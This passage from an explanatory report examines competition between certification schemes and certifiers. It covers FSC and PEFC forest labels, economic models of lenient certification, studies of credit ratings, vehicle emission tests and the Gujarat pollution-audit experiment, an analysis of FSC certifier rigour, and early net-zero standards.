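Competition could still reduce forest protection, even if no standard-setter weakens a rule. *Not seeing the forest for the trees* treats a scheme's effectiveness as a combination of its stringency and the area it covers, and that area depends on how many owners accept the rules. In Russia, FSC made its standard stricter and became less attractive to the owners whose forests the new rule was meant to protect. A competing label with easier rules lets such owners leave FSC without giving up certification.

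How much forest owners lose by switching standards depends on the buyer. In the mid-2010s Södra, the Swedish owners' association with its own mills, paid an extra 10 kronor per cubic metre for wood certified under either FSC or PEFC, and 20 kronor for wood with both certificates. This gave owners selling to Södra a reason to hold both, but not to prefer the stricter one. LEED's FSC-only credit, by contrast, gave builders who wanted the points a reason to choose FSC wood. The pressure that Overdevest describes depends on buyers of that sort, who read the comparisons and treat the labels differently.

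## What economic models predict about competing labels and certifiers, 2006 to 2023

Economists have also found that the effects of label competition depend heavily on what buyers know. They use small mathematical models in which sellers, certifiers and buyers each do what suits them best, given what the others do. The result is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. These models can identify conditions that would lead to leniency and changes that would prevent it, but they cannot establish that a particular standard-setter became lenient.

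### Why a weak product needs a tough certifier

In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) asked why a seller that can choose its own certifier would choose a strict one. Their main example is a company that wants an outside organization to endorse its technology as an industry standard, but the model also covers authors and companies that issue securities.

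The seller first picks a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathize with the seller and how much they care about the product's users. That certifier examines the product, learns how good it is, and endorses or rejects it. It may also demand concessions, such as a lower price. Users then decide whether to adopt the product, knowing which certifier endorsed it.

A tough certifier is more likely to reject a seller's product, but its endorsement persuades more users or lets the seller charge more. The seller therefore wants the most lenient certifier that users will still believe.

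In a hypothetical example, a product is worth between −80 and +20 dollars to each user, with every value equally likely, and nobody knows the value until a certifier examines the product. The average is −30 dollars, so nobody adopts the product without certification. If a certifier approves anything worth more than −20 dollars, approved products are worth zero on average, which is just enough to persuade users. The seller then has a 40 percent chance of approval. A more lenient certifier would approve more often, but users would expect a loss and ignore its endorsement.

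If the product is worth between −60 and +40 dollars to users, the certifier can approve anything worth more than −40, and the seller's chance of approval rises to 80 percent. If it is worth between −40 and +60, the average is already positive and the seller can use the most lenient certifier. Lerner and Tirole find more generally that sellers with more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. A concession can partly make up for a weak product. If a product is worth between −80 and +20 dollars, a price cut of 10 dollars would shift that range to between −70 and +30, and the chance of approval would rise to 60 percent.

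Users in this model can be fully rational and still gain very little. In the first two cases, the approved products are worth nothing to them on average, because the gains from the good ones only offset the losses from the bad ones. A certifier that cared only about users would reject every product worth less than zero, and in the second case the products it approved would be worth 20 dollars on average. Informed users limit how lenient a certifier can be, but the seller has no reason to choose one stricter than that limit.

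Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *Certifying New Technologies*, similarly found that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. But according to Lerner and Tirole, regulation cannot improve on the seller's choices when a product is mildly attractive, and partial regulation makes society worse off when the product is attractive. For example, a seller forced to use a tougher certifier might make smaller price concessions.

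In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested the model on organizations that endorse technical standards. As predicted, better standards tended to go to organizations that were friendlier to their sponsors, which demanded fewer concessions. In such a market, using a lenient certifier can be a sign of a strong product.

The opposite may be true of forest certification, where the worry is that badly run forests seek out lenient certifiers. Users in Lerner and Tirole's model know who gave an endorsement and can discount it, but buyers of FSC wood can't tell which certifier approved it, so a firm loses no sales by choosing a lenient one. The model therefore applies better to how firms choose a standard than to how they choose a certifier.

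Buyers also rarely learn which applicants failed. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, suggest that certifiers keep rejections secret partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma. Secrecy can also strengthen a strict certifier's market position. Buyers who cannot see who was rejected may suspect that a seller with a lesser certificate first tried for a better one and failed, which makes the better one more valuable.

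### An environmental label against an industry label

In Lerner and Tirole's model, each certifier's attitude is fixed. In Fischer and Lyon's *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), two rival standard-setters choose how strict to be. The paper's most vivid example is FSC and SFI. A non-governmental organization (NGO) sets its standard to maximize environmental benefit, and an industry association sets its own to maximize the profits of the firms it certifies. Buyers prefer green products but cannot recognize them without a label. Both labels are free of errors, so no firm gets one without meeting the standard.

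Neither standard-setter in this model tries to make money for itself. Earlier models often assumed that certifiers did, but Fischer and Lyon thought this unrealistic for environmental labels, since NGO schemes are typically close to bankruptcy and industry schemes exist to benefit the firms they certify.

They found that two labels can produce less environmental benefit than the NGO's label alone, even though both are accurate. The outcome depends largely on where the second label's members come from. An invented example shows how:

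| | Firms with the strict label (50 units of benefit each) | Firms with the lenient label (20 units each) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict label alone | 20 | – | 1,000 |
| Rival draws mostly newcomers | 15 | 45 | 1,650 |
| Rival draws mostly defectors | 4 | 35 | 900 |

Each firm that leaves the strict label for the lenient one reduces the environmental benefit by 30 units, and each newcomer adds 20. The lenient label therefore does more good than harm only if it attracts more than three newcomers for every two defectors. In the second row it attracts 40 newcomers and 5 defectors, and in the third row 19 newcomers and 16 defectors. Neither standard changes in any of these cases, so the loss in the last row comes entirely from which label firms choose.

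This comparison depends on what the lenient label's members would have done without it. Norway's small forest owners might have gone uncertified if FSC had been the only label, in which case PEFC added to what certification achieved there. The South Korean forest managers that moved from FSC to PEFC seem more likely to have stayed with FSC if PEFC had not existed.

Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, worked out how strict each standard-setter would be. Suppose that all firms have the same costs and carry a single label. Let *s* be the strictness of the standard and *N* the number of certified firms as a share of potential buyers, with each firm making one unit. Since buyers differ in how much they care about the environment, a larger supply of labelled goods has to attract less interested buyers, and the price settles at *s*(1 − *N*). Meeting the standard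 costs each firm *cs*², where *c* measures how expensive improvements are. A firm's profit is

*s*(1 − *N*) − *cs*².

An NGO raises the standard until this profit falls to zero, at *s* = (1 − *N*)/*c*, because any further increase would drive firms away. An industry association chooses the standard that maximizes profit, which is half as strict. An industry label is therefore worth having in this model, but weaker than one the same firms could have afforded.

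When firms' costs differ, the industry association may choose a stricter standard than the NGO would. A standard that high-cost firms cannot meet limits the supply of labelled goods and keeps prices up, which benefits the firms that meet it. But the environmental benefit is smaller than under the NGO's standard because fewer firms take part, which is another reason not to judge a label by stringency alone.

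Fischer and Lyon then let the two standard-setters compete. If each can offer only one level of certification, several equilibria are possible. Either the NGO or the industry association may end up with the stricter label, and competition may increase environmental protection. If each can offer several levels, as LEED does with Silver, Gold and Platinum, there is only one equilibrium, and it always gives less protection than the NGO would achieve alone.

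The trouble with an easier level is that firms capable of meeting the strict standard may choose it instead. Suppose that there are *N*ₐ low-cost firms, with cost *c*ₐ. They will stay with the strict standard only if

strict standard + basic standard ≤ (1 − *N*ₐ)/*c*ₐ.

The right-hand side is the strictest standard that these firms could afford if there were no basic level. If it equals 60, a basic level of 20 limits the strict level to 40, and each increase in the basic level lowers that limit by the same amount. An NGO without a rival would therefore not add a basic level if low-cost firms made up more than half of those certified, because it would lose more protection from the strict level than it gained from the basic one. A rival can introduce an easier level even if the NGO does not want one, which may be part of why competition reduces protection here.

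These results depend on costs differing between firms. Fischer and Lyon point to a model by Li and van 't Veld (2015) in which every firm pays the same to produce a greener product. Firms in that model don't care how strict their label is, and the industry association has little reason to oppose a demanding one. The Swedish history is closer to Fischer and Lyon's assumption that costs differ, since small owners found FSC's rules harder to bear than the large companies did.

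This is also not strictly a race to the bottom, because the model does not include successive revisions of the standards. Each standard-setter chooses its standard with its rival in mind, and the model compares the outcome with one where the rival does not exist. The model also leaves out critics like those Overdevest described for the early forest schemes, who compared the labels and embarrassed the weaker one.

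### Honest raters and selective sellers

Leniency can appear even if every certifier is honest. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) asked why inflated ratings had become a problem only recently, even though debt issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer can shop among agencies. They argue that the problem arose when assets grew more complex.

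For example, suppose each rater is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others, and the seller publishes only the best rating. With one rater, the errors cancel out on average, so the expected inflation is 0. With two, the seller can publish a rating that is 1 too high unless both raters err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected inflation is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. With three, all err downwards only an eighth of the time, so the expected inflation rises to 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75.

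In this example, adding another honest rater makes the published ratings less accurate on average, even though no rater lowers its standards. The inflation also grows with the size of the raters' errors. A seller with three raters gains at most 0.075 on average if the asset is so simple that raters are never wrong by more than 0.1, but 1.5 if they can be wrong by 2. Raters disagree more about complex assets, so sellers of those assets gain more by shopping for ratings. Similarly, there is more room for honest disagreement about a company's plan for 2040 than about a count of trees left standing.

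Buyers who know that the seller asked two raters and published the better result subtract 0.5 to correct for it, and pay the right price on average. They still lose information, because they cannot tell whether the other rater agreed.

Buyers have more trouble correcting for inflated ratings when they do not know how many raters each seller consulted. Suppose that half of all sellers ask one rater and half ask three. Average inflation is then 0.375, and buyers who subtract that amount from every rating will undervalue the first group and overvalue the second by 0.375 each. These errors cancel out on average, but sellers that ask only one rater lose money and so have a reason to start shopping for ratings.

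Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, also modeled agencies that deliberately inflate ratings, with some investors who take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate more in booms, when there are more such investors and a lower risk that a failure will damage the agency's reputation. Competition can make the market less efficient than a monopoly because it gives issuers more opportunity to shop for favorable ratings.

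A certifier may issue inflated certificates even if buyers aren't fooled, because it cannot credibly promise not to. In *The Credibility of Certifiers*, sellers pay the certifier, and issuing an inflated certificate costs it something. It inflates if issuing the first such certificate costs it less than a seller would pay. Buyers expect this and value all its certificates less, so the certifier earns less than it would if it could credibly promise to be honest. It may still lobby against tighter regulation that only raises its costs. It is more likely to support rules that also make its promise of honesty believable.

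### When it helps to license certifiers

An accreditation body could make such a promise believable, as Isman modelled in another chapter of her thesis on voluntary certification. She starts with buyers, a supplier and a single certifier. Buyers cannot judge quality even after using the product, as with pesticide residues in food or the treatment of workers abroad. The certifier can either carry out a real audit or sell a fake certificate. A fake saves the certifier the cost of an audit and the supplier the cost of meeting the standard, and the certifier can capture the supplier's saving too by charging a higher fee. If the fraud becomes public, buyers never trust that certifier again.

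Isman illustrates the model with a product that is worth 1 to buyers if its quality is high and 0 otherwise. A real audit costs 0.25, and so does meeting the standard. An honest certifier therefore earns 0.5 in each period and a dishonest one earns 1. Buyers discover one fraud in ten. If the certifier values next period's profit at 0.9 of the same profit today, its future honest profits are worth 4.5, and a 10 percent risk of losing them is an expected loss of 0.45. The certifier cheats because the extra 0.5 it earns by cheating exceeds that loss.

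An accreditation body can ensure that the certifier does at least part of the audit work. The certifier then has to pay for that part whether or not it cheats, so it gains less by cheating. But accreditation also weakens the certifier's incentive to be honest, because the licence fee reduces its future profits and leaves it with less to lose.

Isman's formulas imply that an accreditation body that costs 0.125 per period to run, plus a small amount for inspections, should enforce about 71 percent of the audit work. At that level, the extra profit from cheating falls to 0.32, which equals the expected loss of future business. After all costs, society gains about 0.36 per period instead of nothing.

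A profit-maximizing licensor would also stop the cheating if buyers can judge what accreditation is worth, but it would enforce all of the audit work instead of 71 percent. Stricter enforcement makes cheating less tempting, so the licensor can raise its fee from 0.14 to 0.22 without making the certifier cheat again. The additional inspections protect nobody, and society's gain falls to 0.344. Isman's illustration compares this with 0.356, but she values future profit there at 19/22, or about 0.86, which is below the 0.88 that her conditions require for accreditation to work.

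The case against profit-maximizing accreditation bodies is much stronger if buyers trust any accreditation. A body that inspected nothing could then charge the certifier nearly the full price of the product until someone exposed the fraud. If the chance of exposure is one in ten each period, that would take ten periods on average. Isman concludes that accreditation bodies should not be profit-maximizing companies, and that where buyers are this trusting, the state should either stop such companies from competing with a public accreditation body or teach buyers the difference. She sees some support in research on China, which found fake certificates for the ISO 9001 management standard mainly among certifiers accredited by private bodies without international recognition.

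If buyers understand too little about accreditation to ask for it, a certifier that wants to cheat can stay unaccredited without losing customers. Accreditation then has to be compulsory. Owners of consumer labels such as FSC usually require it, because a scandal at one certifier would hurt the whole label's reputation. Where accreditation is optional, as in the draft ISO net-zero standard, its value depends on customers and investors asking for it.

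Isman also looked for signs that recognized accreditation encourages firms to seek certification. Uruguay's accreditation body gained international recognition in 2011, while Nicaragua's did not. Using surveys of 232 firms, she estimates that recognition was associated with a 21-percentage-point rise in the share of Uruguayan firms with international certificates, relative to Nicaragua. But her estimates imply that Uruguay's share rose by less than 3 points while Nicaragua's fell by 18. Something that happened in Nicaragua could therefore explain most of the result, which Isman treats as only suggestive.

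The model assumes a monopoly certifier because honesty is most likely under monopoly. A certifier with rivals may have to cut its fees, which would leave it less future profit to lose by cheating and make its audits less reliable. If competition reduced the honest profit in the example from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected loss from cheating would fall from 0.45 to 0.18. Isman cites work by Strausz (2005) showing that certifiers may need to charge even more than a monopoly price before honesty is more profitable than cheating.

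### Conditions that favour leniency or rigour

Who pays the certifier matters, but certifiers paid by sellers do not always inflate their results. Issuers paid for credit ratings for decades before the inflation that Skreta and Veldkamp set out to explain. Reputation does not guarantee honesty either. Isman notes that a French court held the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 over ruptured breast implants, yet the company's revenues grew steadily in the following years.

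The table lists conditions that make certifiers or their published verdicts more lenient or stricter. Some remedies in the last column follow from a model's logic, but its creators did not test them.

| Condition | Towards leniency | Towards rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The seller, who will pay extra for a favourable result | Anyone, if the fee is the same whatever the result |
| Who chooses | The seller, who can try several certifiers and hide the worst verdicts | An outside body, or a seller that must publish every verdict |
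| What buyers can see | One label shared by strict and lenient certifiers | Which certifier gave approval, and how strict it is |
| Reputation at stake | Low fees, little concern for the future, or buyers who forget scandals | Profitable future business that a scandal would end |
| Cost of being caught | Fraud rarely comes to light, and accreditation is optional or sold for profit | Regular inspections by a licensor that does not seek profit, with a licence required to operate |

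## Studies of clients who choose their own examiner, 2011 to 2023

Economists have studied several markets in which clients choose their own examiner, including bond ratings, vehicle emission tests, pollution audits of Indian factories, food safety certificates and FSC's forest audits. The law required the vehicle tests and factory audits, and American companies that issued bonds received ratings whether or not they paid for them. Food producers and forest firms could do without a certificate, although they might lose customers. In all five markets, clients had some reason to prefer a lenient examiner. The researchers wanted to know how strongly clients acted on that preference, whether examiners accommodated it, and what might stop them from doing so.

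### Credit ratings and emission tests

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Companies pay for these ratings, and a better one lets them borrow more cheaply. A third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers from 1997 and became a serious competitor. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. From 1995–2000 to 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

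Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared the two older agencies' ratings across industries where Fitch gained more or less market share. They calculated Fitch's share in each industry and year from about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006. Where that share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the older agencies' ratings of firms were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to one firm in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. After controls for each firm's finances and permanent characteristics, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and became less statistically certain.

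Ratings could have risen because firms had become safer, so Becker and Milbourn also checked how well the ratings predicted default. Many investors are allowed to hold only bonds in the upper part of the rating scale, called "investment grade". In one version of the test, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated above that line when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high. Ratings also predicted bond yields less accurately as Fitch's share grew.

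The ratings shopping that Skreta and Veldkamp modelled is an unlikely cause here. Moody's and S&P rate almost all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company cannot stop either agency from publishing a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which gave it less reason to protect that reputation.

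The main difficulty for Becker and Milbourn is that Fitch did not enter industries at random and may have grown fastest where ratings were going to rise anyway. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and repeated the test with market shares predicted only from Fitch's position in 1995, and the results held. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that unobserved features of industries still distorted the estimate. Once they controlled for these, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

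Research on other markets gives some support to each side. *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (HKUST, 2023), a summary from a Hong Kong business school, describes a worldwide study that linked greater market power among the global agencies to stricter ratings. In Japan, S&P's ratings rose after American regulators recognized a domestic rival, weakening S&P's position there. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, studied ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient itself, so competition from a lenient newcomer does not always make its rivals more lenient.

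Becker and Milbourn also cite research that found competition improved the work of equity analysts, who recommend shares. Investors indirectly pay these analysts, whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. By contrast, companies pay the rating agencies that judge them, and the agencies first rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before repayment is due. Validators of corporate climate targets are in much the same position as rating agencies in both respects.

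A garage that tests vehicle emissions has less to fear from losing credibility than a rating agency, which has to worry that investors will stop believing it. The driver wants a pass and has little reason to care whether it is accurate, because the extra pollution affects other people. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers argue that competition is especially likely to encourage leniency where rules restrict price competition, since a garage that cannot offer a lower price can still offer an easier test.

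Garages do not choose their locations at random either, and places with many garages may also have cleaner cars, which would help explain the higher pass rates without any misconduct. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, reports a result that is harder to explain this way. When a state tightened its emission limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, so the tests became less strict in practice than the regulations implied. If the limit fell from 100 units to 80, for example, most cars that used to record about 90 would suddenly record 80 or less. Pierce and Snyder also found that the number of test results dropped abruptly at the legal limit, as one would expect if inspectors nudged borderline cars below it.

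### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike these researchers, who could only study markets as they were, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed one in an experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the regulator. The plants normally choose and pay the auditor. Over two years, the researchers compared plants that kept this system with plants they had randomly assigned to a new one.

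Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not pick a friendly auditor or threaten to withhold the money. They also sent technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

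Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

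Because the researchers assigned the new system at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of bonds or cars. It does not show which part of the system produced the effect. A regulator that assigned auditors at random but left out the central fund and the back-checks might see a smaller effect, or none. A two-year experiment also cannot establish whether plants and auditors would eventually find ways around the new rules.

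### How rigorous are FSC's certifiers?

Food producers face a choice more like that of forest firms. Supermarkets often ask their suppliers for a certificate under the food safety standard of the British Retail Consortium (BRC), and several certifiers audit against it. Auditors grade each site by the number and seriousness of the failings they find. In *Choosing Certifiers*, Bar and Zheng (2019) used data on certified sites to model each site's choice of certifier, and found that producers favoured lenient ones. When Isman wrote her thesis, she knew of no other attempt to measure firms' preference for leniency in voluntary certification.

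Bar and Zheng's results do not show how many producers would give up the certificate if every certifier became strict. Food safety also differs from forestry in that unsafe food can make customers ill, whereas someone who buys a table will never find out how the forest was managed. Isman therefore studied both the preference for leniency and its effect on participation, using FSC's records. (Her university catalogues the thesis under the name Obst.)

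A critic quoted by Reuters Events described the competition between FSC's certifiers as a race to the bottom in audit rigour. Isman's data cover forests that held an FSC certificate for at least one year between 2015 and 2019, in regions with about a third of all FSC certificates. These regions include most of the Americas, large parts of Asia, and parts of Africa and Europe. She recorded 6,250 yearly decisions about whether to be certified and by whom, and counted the major violations in 3,810 years of audits. Only a quarter of these counts were above zero.

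Her model treats the number of violations that a certifier can be expected to report as a product:

expected reports = baseline violations × relative rigour.

Baseline violations measure how poorly a forest complies. They are the number of violations that Certifier 1, the largest certifier, would report if the forest were near its headquarters and no inspector from the accreditation body were present. Relative rigour is the share of baseline violations that a given certifier reports in a given audit.

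Suppose that Certifier A's forests have four baseline violations each and it reports half of them, while Certifier B's forests have one each and it reports them all. A reports two violations per forest and B only one, so A looks stricter even though B is twice as rigorous. Isman's adjustments for forests' characteristics and for the choice of certifier are meant to avoid this mistake. The second adjustment raised her estimate for Certifier 7, the most lenient, from 42 to 56 percent of the violations that Certifier 1 would report.

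Even after these adjustments, the certifiers differ widely. Certifier 6, the strictest of the large ones, reports 54 percent more violations than Certifier 1 would in the same forest, and about three times as many as Certifier 7 would. Isman's ranking is consistent with the accreditation body's own decisions, since the two certifiers it partly or temporarily suspended between 2011 and 2020 are both among the three most lenient. Still, differences between forests explain far more of the variation in reported violations than differences between certifiers do.

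The same certifier is also stricter in some audits than in others. When the accreditation body, ASI, inspected an audit, the certifier reported 121 percent more violations than in similar audits that ASI did not inspect. If the inspections caused this increase, certifiers report less than half as many violations in an ordinary audit as they would under observation. ASI inspected only 3 percent of audits. It chooses them partly based on signs of lenient certifiers or poor compliance, so some of the increase could come from forests that had more violations to begin with, although Isman controls for many of these signs. Certifiers also reported about 29 percent fewer violations for every 10,000 kilometres between the region and their headquarters, perhaps because head office has less control over distant auditors.

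### What leniency is worth to a forest firm

Isman had to infer from firms' choices how much they value leniency. A single certifier's expected rigour varies because ASI inspects it more often in some regions and years than in others. If forest firms avoid the certifier when and where they expect more inspections, after accounting for its fee and general popularity, they probably dislike the extra rigour.

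Popularity can also affect rigour, because ASI tends to inspect larger certifiers more often. A popular certifier could therefore appear to attract clients by being strict. To avoid this error, Isman uses only the differences in rigour and fees that she can predict from the number of similarly experienced rivals each certifier faces.

A 1 percent increase in the share of violations a certifier reports reduces a firm's probability of choosing it by about 12 percent, roughly three times the effect of a 1 percent increase in its fee. The premium for a more lenient certifier, one that reports about 20 percentage points fewer of the baseline violations, is just over 4,000 dollars, or about 44 percent of the average fee the model predicts. It ranges from 1,500 to 10,000 dollars across firms.

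Firms would pay almost as much, about $3,500 on average, to stay with the certifier they used the year before. This helps explain why they rarely switch even though they value leniency. For most firms, leniency probably matters when they first apply for certification, or when ASI suspends their certifier and they have to find another.

Avoiding one reported violation is worth much more, about 22,600 dollars at the median. To check whether this was plausible, Isman read 20 randomly chosen audits. Most of the violations were cheap to correct, for example by buying protective clothing for loggers. About a third required a larger investment, such as an environmental assessment before building a road. Correcting a very small share meant limiting the harvest, which could cost more than 100,000 dollars. If 60 percent of corrections cost 1,000 dollars, 30 percent cost 10,000 and 10 percent cost 100,000,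 the average is 13,600 dollars. The model's figure is higher, but of the same order of magnitude.

The evidence that firms prefer leniency is stronger than the evidence for any particular price. Certifiers would not disclose their fees, so Isman predicted them from her survey of forest managers, which had a response rate of 21 percent. Without her correction for ASI's behaviour, the estimated effect of rigour on the average firm's choice is less than a tenth as large. She also describes the standard errors as not yet fully corrected.

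### Why total quality rises and then falls

A stricter FSC would catch more violations in the forests it certifies, but some firms would leave and no longer have to correct anything. Isman simulated both effects for 2019. She measured total quality by the expected number of reported violations, since firms must correct major violations to keep their certificates. The total includes every forest in her data, counting zero for those without a certificate.

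In one set of simulations, she imposed a minimum level of rigour on all certifiers worldwide. Certifiers below the minimum moved up to it, and those above it kept their existing level. Forest firms could then change certifier or leave, and certifiers could change their fees.

| Increase in minimum rigour | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| None | 23 percent of the forests no longer have a certificate |
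| 100 percent | Quality among certified forests rises by 13 percent, and another 4 percent of all the forests leave |
| 160 percent | Total quality peaks, 12 percent above its starting point |
| About 250 percent | The gain in total quality has disappeared |
| Enough to make all certifiers equally strict | Quality among certified forests is up by 167 percent, but certifiers have lost 81 percent of their profits from FSC forest certification |

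Beyond the last row, participation approaches zero. The minimum can more than double before total quality falls because it starts low. In Isman's estimates, the most lenient combination of certifier, region and year has a relative rigour of 16 percent. An increase of 160 percent would raise that to about 42 percent, slightly above the current average of 39 percent. Up to about that level, the new minimum mostly affects unusually lenient audits. Any further increase affects most certifiers' clients.

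Forest firms' costs explain why so many then leave. At the median, a firm expects to spend about 8,500 dollars a year correcting the violations its certifier reports. After paying for these corrections and the audit, it is about 9,000 dollars better off with the certificate than without it. If its certifier reported twice as many violations, the corrections would cost another 8,500 dollars and leave the firm only about 500 dollars better off. This estimate combines two medians, so it is only a rough guide to any actual firm. Many firms would therefore still benefit from the certificate after a modest increase in rigour, but a large increase would eliminate the benefit for many of them at once.

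When a firm leaves, FSC loses all the corrections the firm would have made, including those it was already making under lenient audits. Past the peak, these losses grow faster than the gains from the forests that remain.

Isman also simulated suspending the most lenient certifiers worldwide, because FSC cannot directly set how rigorous a certifier is, but ASI can suspend those that are too lenient.

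| Certifiers suspended | Change in certified forests | Violation reports gained from stricter audits | Violation reports lost because forests leave | Change in total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most lenient | −5.9% | 62 | 48 | +2.5% |
| The two most lenient | −12.9% | 121 | 99 | +3.7% |
| The three most lenient | −15.1% | 145 | 117 | +4.9% |

Total quality rises in all three cases, although departures cancel most of the gain. Suspending all three certifiers raises the minimum rigour available in the average market by only 29 percent, so these simulations never reach the range in which total quality falls. These results suggest that FSC has no reason to tolerate its most lenient certifiers, but that suspensions alone are unlikely to transform certified forestry.

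Suspending a certifier is more disruptive than ordering it to be stricter. If the most lenient certifier were ordered to become as strict as the next one in each market, participation would fall by 1.2 percent, compared with 5.9 percent under suspension. Total quality would also rise by less, 0.7 percent compared with 2.5 percent, because suspension forces firms to move or leave, and some move to a much stricter certifier whose location or other features they like. But if the three most lenient certifiers were targeted, an equivalent order would raise total quality by more than suspension would, 7.9 percent compared with 4.9 percent.

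Isman estimates that suspending the most lenient certifier would cost forest firms about $0.5 million and the certifier $1.5 million, while its competitors would gain $1.2 million. She estimates the benefit to consumers at $24 million. That figure relies on what people in surveys said they would pay for certified wood, which often exceeds what they pay in shops. It also assumes that the label's value rises in proportion to the violations reported, even though fewer than half of consumers surveyed in 33 countries had ever noticed the label. The estimate of consumer benefits is therefore less reliable than the forecast of more corrections.

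The simulations leave out several possible reactions. Certifiers that remain in the market might become stricter to avoid suspension, and firms that expect stricter audits might commit fewer violations. Both would improve the result. Isman also holds the price premium for certified wood constant. If buyers noticed the improvement and paid more, fewer firms would leave, and the peak would come at a higher level of rigour. Her data include only forests that were certified at some time before or during this period, so she cannot tell whether a more credible label would attract others.

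### Remedies for compulsory audits and voluntary labels

Of the five main studies, only the Gujarat experiment tested a remedy by introducing it. Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and, later, pay for accuracy worked there as a package. Isman's evidence on ASI inspections comes from real audits, which ASI did not choose at random. She only simulated the effects of suspensions and a higher minimum. The studies of credit ratings, emission tests and food safety certificates describe how examiners or clients behaved, without testing a remedy.

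In 2021 the environmental group Earthsight called for something close to the Gujarat system in forestry, with certifiers assigned at random and paid from a fund. Isman's data cannot show what effect this would have. She suggests that FSC may hesitate because the change could raise costs beyond what forest firms would accept. FSC and ASI have since worked to reduce fraud within certifiers. According to FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices*, ASI drew on a 2024 analysis of certification in China and on workshops with certifiers in early 2025. It advises certifiers on risks such as undeclared conflicts of interest among the auditors they recruit. This advice may help a certifier that wants honest auditors, but the forest firm still chooses and pays the certifier.

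The success in Gujarat also depended on the law, which required plants to be audited, so more accurate reports pressured them to pollute less. A forest firm can avoid an honest auditor by giving up the FSC label, which by Isman's estimates would cost the median firm only about $9,000 a year. Random assignment would stop firms from shopping for certifiers under FSC, but it would not stop them from moving to PEFC or going without a certificate.

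Isman concludes that FSC could make its audits stricter, but only moderately. She argues that reducing environmental damage further would require buyers to pay substantially more for certified wood or governments to make the corresponding rules compulsory.

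## How net-zero criteria multiplied, 2015 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, a UN-backed campaign, ISO and a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General each published net-zero criteria meant to make pledges more demanding or more alike. Forest owners, by contrast, had set up rival labels because they disliked FSC's rules. By the end of 2022, a company could compare its plans with these three sets of net-zero criteria and with SBTi's own standard. The four had mostly the same requirements for a good plan, but differed greatly in whether anyone could reject a company.

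### SBTi's first net-zero standard

CDP, a charity that collects companies' environmental data, launched SBTi in 2015 with the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF. SBTi dates Version 1.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard to 28 October 2021 and kept that version in force until 10 April 2023.

The standard requires a company to set two targets. The near-term target must be met five to ten years after the company submits it. The long-term target reduces emissions to a residual level, which is what would remain even if the world reached net zero and limited warming to 1.5°C. The company must then neutralize these residual emissions by removing an equal amount of carbon from the atmosphere and storing it permanently. The residual level depends on the industry. In examples that ISO later took from SBTi's work, cement companies must cut emissions by 95 percent by 2050, and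 forestry and agriculture companies by 72 percent. A cement maker that started with a million tonnes a year would therefore have 50,000 tonnes a year left to neutralize.

Version 1.0 was more lenient about Scope 3 in the near term than in the long term. A company needed a near-term Scope 3 target only if those emissions made up at least 40 percent of its total, and that target had to cover two-thirds of them. The long-term target had to cover 90 percent of Scope 3 emissions. Carbon credits, which are tradeable certificates for emissions that someone else has cut or removed, did not count as cuts towards either target.

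SBTi also validated the targets itself and could refuse a weak one.

### Race to Zero and its partners

The UN's High-Level Climate Champions, who encourage climate action by companies, cities and investors, launched Race to Zero in June 2020. Oxford Net Zero's *Race to Zero Criteria Consultations* calls it an "umbrella" campaign because companies join through a partner initiative rather than directly. According to the campaign's minimum criteria, each initiative at first wrote to the Champions to explain how its members' commitments qualified. An independent Expert Peer Review Group now vets the partners, and the partners are responsible for their members.

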